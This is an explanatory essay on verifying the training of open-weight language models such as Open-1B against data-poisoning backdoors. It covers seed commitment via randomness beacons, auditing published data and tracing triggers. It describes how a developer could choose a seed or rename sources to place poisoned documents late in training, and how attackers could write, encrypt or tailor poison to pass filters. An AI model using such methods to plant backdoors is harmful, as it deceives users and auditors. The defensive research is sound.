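The attacker in these theorems can choose every random number. A developer that generates its starting weights from a published seed with a standard generator has much less freedom. Suppose the developer fixes a secret vector and searches for a seed that happens to produce the Fourier backdoor. The secret vector has about a one in ten chance of shifting a randomly drawn hidden unit's cosine to within 0.05 turns of a half turn. With 100 hidden units, about one seed in 10¹⁰⁰ would make this happen for all of them, so the search is hopeless.

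An auditor can therefore close most of this gap by regenerating the starting weights with independently written software. The danger is greater if a developer publishes the starting weights as a file without explaining where they came from.

The seed still gives the developer some influence, because it also sets the order of the data. Open-1B's code shuffles documents only within each shard, so documents in the same shard reach the model close together. If 250 poisoned documents were all in one shard, about one seed in eleven would put them in the last tenth of the run, leaving less clean training afterwards to weaken the backdoor. Finding such a seed takes almost no computation, because the developer only has to work out the order of the shards.

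Donaghy and colleagues used the seed 42 for the whole run. This is mildly reassuring, because programmers often choose 42 as a joke, and a developer who had searched thousands of seeds for a useful one would be unlikely to end up with such a familiar number. But the order of the shards also depends on a hash of each source's name, so renaming a source from "web" to "webpages" would change the order without changing the seed. Developers make many such arbitrary choices, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tried several versions.

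Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's rule, which calculates the seed from the data and a number the developer chooses, has the same weakness, because the developer can try many numbers before training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. For a public release, a public randomness beacon may be simpler. This is a service that publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. The procedure could be:

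1. The developer publishes a hash of the data, code and settings, and names a future time.
2. At that time, the beacon publishes its number.
3. The developer hashes the two values together to get the seed, and training starts.

The developer commits to its choices before the number exists, so it cannot search for one it likes. The main loophole is restarting. Open-1B's developers abandoned earlier attempts because of genuine faults, but a dishonest developer could claim a fault whenever it disliked the seed. Developers should therefore publish the commitment for every attempt, including abandoned ones, and explain why each ended.

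*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) proposes using a beacon to select the training documents as well. A developer could not then be sure that its poisoned documents would be selected, so it would have to plant more of them, which might make them easier to find. But the gain could be small. Olmo 3's developers sampled about 236 million documents from a pool of 2.5 billion for one stage of training. If a beacon had made that selection, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the sample would have needed about 2,650 in the pool, or about one document in a million.

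### Harm learned from honest data

A model can behave badly even if nobody intended it to. Training text taken from the web contains prejudice, false claims and instructions for crimes, and developers filter it with mixed success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing text about whole fields of science, such as those related to biological weapons, can durably reduce what a model knows about them. Filtering works less well against toxic language or a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

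Clean training text may not make a model safe either. Language models can infer general facts that no single document states, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered text. Behaviour also depends on more than the data. Chang and colleagues' models had the same data and code but different random seeds, and they were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which nobody could have predicted by reading the text.

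Some training text comes from other models, whose own training may be secret. Zingg and colleagues point out that Apertus's developers used model-written answers in a late stage of training, and that a model can inherit traits from another model by learning from its answers. A match would confirm which answers the developers used, but not which traits Apertus inherited from them.

### Can anyone inspect that much text?

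The case for exact repeatability relies on a comparison with open-source software, which Zingg and colleagues argue fails. People write code for other people to read, and a reviewer can usually work out what a program does from its text. A model's weights are not so clearly linked to its behaviour, and its training data is too large to inspect closely enough, by hand or with automated tools. Users of a fully open model therefore still have to trust its developer.

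They acknowledge Open-1B as a working example of verifiable training for a model with about a billion weights, but say the method is too inefficient for the most capable models. They expect attested training to become more practical as chips improve, but expect it only to shift trust from the developer to the chip manufacturer. This objection applies less to exact replay, because auditors can use chips from several manufacturers and need not trust any one of them, though the auditors must still trust the arithmetic library and each other's reports.

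Zingg and colleagues are right that the training data is too large for a person to read. At 300 tokens a minute without a break, one person would need about 2,500 years to read Open-1B's training text. But the text takes up roughly 1.6 terabytes, so a computer that reads a gigabyte per second could search it for a phrase in about half an hour.

The hard part of finding poisoned documents is knowing what to look for. Those in Souly and colleagues' main experiment should be fairly easy to find, because each contains hundreds of random tokens. Suppose a filter catches all of them and also flags one harmless document in 10,000. For Open-1B, it would flag about 30,000 documents, which one person could check in about three months of full-time work at a minute each.

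A careful attacker would write more natural text. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which attackers encrypted the poisoned content, and other research in which the harmful text never appeared word for word in the training data. An attacker who knows the published filter can also write documents that pass it.

Still, a match makes searching the published data more informative. Without one, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has learned little about the model, because the developer may have trained it on something else. After a full match, the auditor knows that any poisoned examples must be in the published data, and can search it again as tools improve, even for models already released.

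A searchable record is most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a user discovers that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code. Investigators could search the record for documents containing the phrase and work out which training steps used them. They could also rerun part of the training without those documents and compare the results. If the developer had published only the weights, investigators could confirm the behaviour but would have little chance of tracing its cause.

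Investigators might still be unable to say who was responsible for poisoned documents. Zingg and colleagues stress that a developer can blame them on somebody else, since it collected its data from public sources. The record narrows this down for Open-1B because all of its text comes from four public corpora, so investigators could compare the published files with the original copies. If a poisoned document were missing from the originals, suspicion would fall on Open-1B's developers. If it were in both, it could have come from the corpus's maintainers, the author of the web page, or a developer who had posted the page for others to collect.

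Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters dishonest developers when detection is unlikely. Their criticism is fair for releases whose training nobody can replay. But with exact hashes, each altered step leaves permanent evidence that anyone might check later, so a developer has to consider future auditors with better tools and cheaper computers. A developer who poisons the data also risks being caught later, but the risk is smaller because finding poisoned data takes luck or skill as well as computing power.

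After the poison was found, the model would still need to be repaired. Zingg and colleagues note that quick fixes such as further training sometimes only hide a fault, so retraining is the only sure remedy. Restarting from a published checkpoint would save little of that work. If 250 poisoned documents were spread at random through Open-1B's run, the first would appear on average around step 500, so a clean restart would have to repeat more than 99% of the training. People who had already downloaded the old weights could go on using them.

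A developer could also let a regulator replay the training and search the data in private. Zingg and colleagues suggest this kind of access as an alternative to full publication. They warn that an inspector who cannot connect the weights to the data may be examining files that the developer never used. An exact match would remove that uncertainty without requiring the developer to publish anything. But if somebody later discovered a new trigger, only the regulator could search the data for it.
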